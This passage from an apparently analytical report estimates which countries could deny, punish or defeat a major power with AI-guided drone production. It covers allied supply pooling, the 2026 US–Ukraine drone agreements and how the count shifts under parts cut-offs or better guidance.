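| South Korea | Partial: own chips and models | Weak: no recent war | Judgement |
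| Japan | Partial: American models and chips | Weak: no recent war | Judgement |
| India | Partial: open and American models | Partial: loitering munitions in 2025 | Judgement |
| Larger European states | Partial: own models behind the leaders | Weak: mostly through drones sent to Ukraine | Judgement |
| Gulf states | Partial: imported American processors | Weak: needed help against drones | CBS News, judgement |

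### Who passes alone

The count assumes that each of the twelve countries has a good AI model, since any of them could download one, and that each can still buy parts. Denial means stopping an invasion by land or sea, and it requires at least a partial mark for weapons output. Punishment also requires the ability to keep making long-range weapons in large numbers. Defeat requires strong marks for weapons output, electricity and AI.

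| Task | Who passes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | All except the Gulf states | 11 |
| Punishment | United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel, Turkey, South Korea, India | 9 |
| Defeat | Possibly the United States and China | 2 at most |

Japan and the larger European states fail the punishment test only because they make so few long-range weapons. For example, Britain plans to give Ukraine more than 1,000 long-range strike drones in a winter aid package, according to UNIAN's *Українські ударні дрони вироблятимуть у Британії*. Russia launched that many long-range drones every four days in 2025. The Gulf states could hurt a rival with the aircraft and missiles they have bought, but they could not replace those weapons on their own.

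### What allies add

Kancs gives a simple formula for the supplies a country can expect in a crisis:

effective supply = own supply + (A × allies' supply)

A is the fraction of its allies' supply that the country can get, from 0 to 1. It depends on contracts, export rules, transport and how much the allies need for themselves. A country that makes 100,000 drones and whose allies have another million has 600,000 if A is 0.5, but 150,000 if A is 0.05.

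Russia has already gained a lot from its ally North Korea. Revels and Uribe report that North Korea sent it more than 5.8 million artillery rounds, perhaps 40 per cent of all Russian shells.

Ukraine's partners have begun to make its drones in their own factories. Britain agreed on 21 November to produce and pay for medium- and long-range models, according to the Kyiv Independent's *UK to produce 'middle strike,' long-range drones for Ukraine in Britain*. Germany will finance a joint venture that should make several thousand reconnaissance drones in 2027, according to Report's *Ukraine, Germany to jointly produce reconnaissance drones* (2026). These numbers are small compared with the 7–8 million drones a year that Ukraine expects to make, but Russia can't bomb factories in Britain or Germany without attacking NATO.

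The European Commission also plans to spend €1 billion on drone production with Ukraine, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine and the EU Have Taken the First Step* (2026). At €400 per drone, the full sum would buy 2.5 million drones, about four months of Ukraine's expected output.

If allies pooled their production fully, all twelve could pass for denial and punishment. The Gulf states could buy a steady supply of drones and interceptors, while Japan and Europe could share the cost of long-range weapons. Only two would pass for defeat, as before, but they would be groups led by the United States and China instead of single countries.

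A third group might form without either of them. Europe, Ukraine, Turkey, South Korea and Japan together would have large shipyards, shell factories and drone makers. The group would still lack the best AI models and enough rare earths, and many of its members rely on American interceptors. It could probably deny and punish Russia, but Russia's nuclear weapons would make defeating it extremely dangerous.

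### The American and Ukrainian drone agreements

The United States and Ukraine have good reasons to pool production. The United States has leading AI and far more money, while Ukraine has mass production and experienced crews. But by late 2026 they had agreed on much less than the headlines suggested.

In July, two unnamed sources told RFE/RL that the United States and Ukraine had signed a statement of intent on drones (*US, Ukraine Reach Breakthrough Agreement On Drone Cooperation*). It would let Ukraine export drones to the United States for military testing, but it was not a production contract.

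Ukraine's official statements fit this description. On 22 July, *The President Discussed the Results of the Ankara Summit* (President of Ukraine, 2026) confirmed that Ukraine could now send drones for testing but called the Drone Deal a "future" agreement. Zelensky met Trump six days later, and the official account (President of Ukraine, 2026) mentioned licences to make Patriot interceptors but no drone deal.

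Ukraine's full Drone Deals with other countries go further. According to the President of Ukraine (2026), they include money for joint production and the transfer of technology. Zelensky had signed nine by 7 July. On 17 November, he said there were 11 and that he hoped the United States would join later (Interfax-Ukraine, *Україна підписала 11 drone deal, ще 10 готуються до підписання*).

The first exports were tiny. *Zelenskiy says US, Ukraine moving forward on joint drone production* (Popeski, Shalal and Chiacu, 2026) cites a source who said that six Ukrainian companies could export about 100 drones each. Ukraine uses that total of 600 in roughly an hour and a half. If Ukraine could spare a million drones a year, those exports would put A at 0.0006. Six hundred drones may be enough for testing, but they add almost nothing to American supply.

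A was low for good reasons. Ukraine wanted to protect its companies' designs and keep enough weapons for its own war, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine and US preparing new defense agreement*. Zelensky wants a joint factory in the United States, which would avoid some export problems, but in July officials were still working out the details.

A country that pools resources with willing allies can gain good weapons but may have to wait for more suppliers. In March the US Army asked Perennial Autonomy, an American company active in Ukraine, for 13,000 Merops interceptor drones and 10,000 Bumblebee reconnaissance and strike drones for the Middle East. The drones reached the American military within days, but CBS News found that American forces could not use them for weeks because Ukrainian components arrived late. The interceptors needed Ukrainian radio beacons and warheads, and Ukrainian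 experts had to help connect them to American radars.

The Patriot licence could take much longer to help. Trump promised it at a NATO summit in July, according to Military Times' *Testing is now underway Zelenskyy confirms progress on major US defense deals* (2026). Japan has had a similar licence for many years and makes only a few dozen Patriots a year. Ukraine would need a factory, trained workers and the same scarce parts Lockheed is trying to buy.

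### How the count changes

| Assumption | Denial | Punishment | Defeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country alone, with parts for sale | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Allies pool production fully | 12 | 12 | 2 groups |
| China cuts off parts for everyone else | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| China cuts off only the United States and its partners | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| AI guidance means one-fifth as many drones | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| Only American industry doubles every year, for three years | 11 | 9 | 1 |

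*A Chinese cut-off* of parts would most hurt the countries that make the most cheap drones. In the third row, Russia, Ukraine and Iran all fail once their stocks run out, because they score poorly on parts. That is too harsh on Russia, which would still have artillery, missiles and nuclear weapons. The fourth row is more realistic, since China would be unlikely to cut off its own partners in a war with the United States. Ukraine might still recover within months by paying more for parts from elsewhere.

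*Better guidance* would mostly help rich countries whose arms industries are small. Russia launched about 274 long-range drones a day in 2025. If guidance reduced the number needed to a fifth, about 55 a day would do the same damage. That is 20,000 a year, or $700 million at $35,000 each. Japan or Europe could easily afford that and could probably build the factories. But the estimates of how far AI guidance reduces the number of drones needed do not come from long-range drones, which face more interceptors, so the reduction could be much smaller.

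If industry doubled every year, fewer countries could be capable of defeating an opponent. After three years, American manufacturing would be eight times its current size and three to five times China's, if China's did not grow. If South Korea's industry doubled yearly instead, it would need more than three years to catch up with China's, because it starts at roughly a tenth of the size, so the number of capable countries would stay at two for the first three years.

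### Where informed people would disagree

The finding that two countries, the United States and China, could defeat a major power is the easiest to dispute. Supporters of the first view could lower the American mark for weapons output to partial, because the United States makes few small drones and ran short of interceptors against Iran. Only China would then pass. Supporters of the third view could instead exclude China, because its forces have not used AI in a major war. Anyone who accepts both objections, or who thinks nuclear weapons rule out defeating a major power, would conclude that no country passes.

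The definition of "alone" affects Ukraine's result the most. Its arms industry received $6.7 billion of foreign support in 2025, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Ukrainian Defense Industry* (2026). Without that money, Ukraine would make far fewer drones and might fail even at denial.

Of the countries that pass for denial, Iran is the most doubtful. It could probably inflict very heavy losses on a land invasion, but it could not keep American and Israeli aircraft out of its airspace. If denial includes stopping an air campaign by a superpower, Iran fails, and several other countries might too.

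The count probably understates how many countries worldwide are capable of denial. It treats Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Poland as one entry, although some of them could pass separately. The tables also omit North Korea, Pakistan and Taiwan, each of which has an arms industry and a strong reason to prepare for an invasion.
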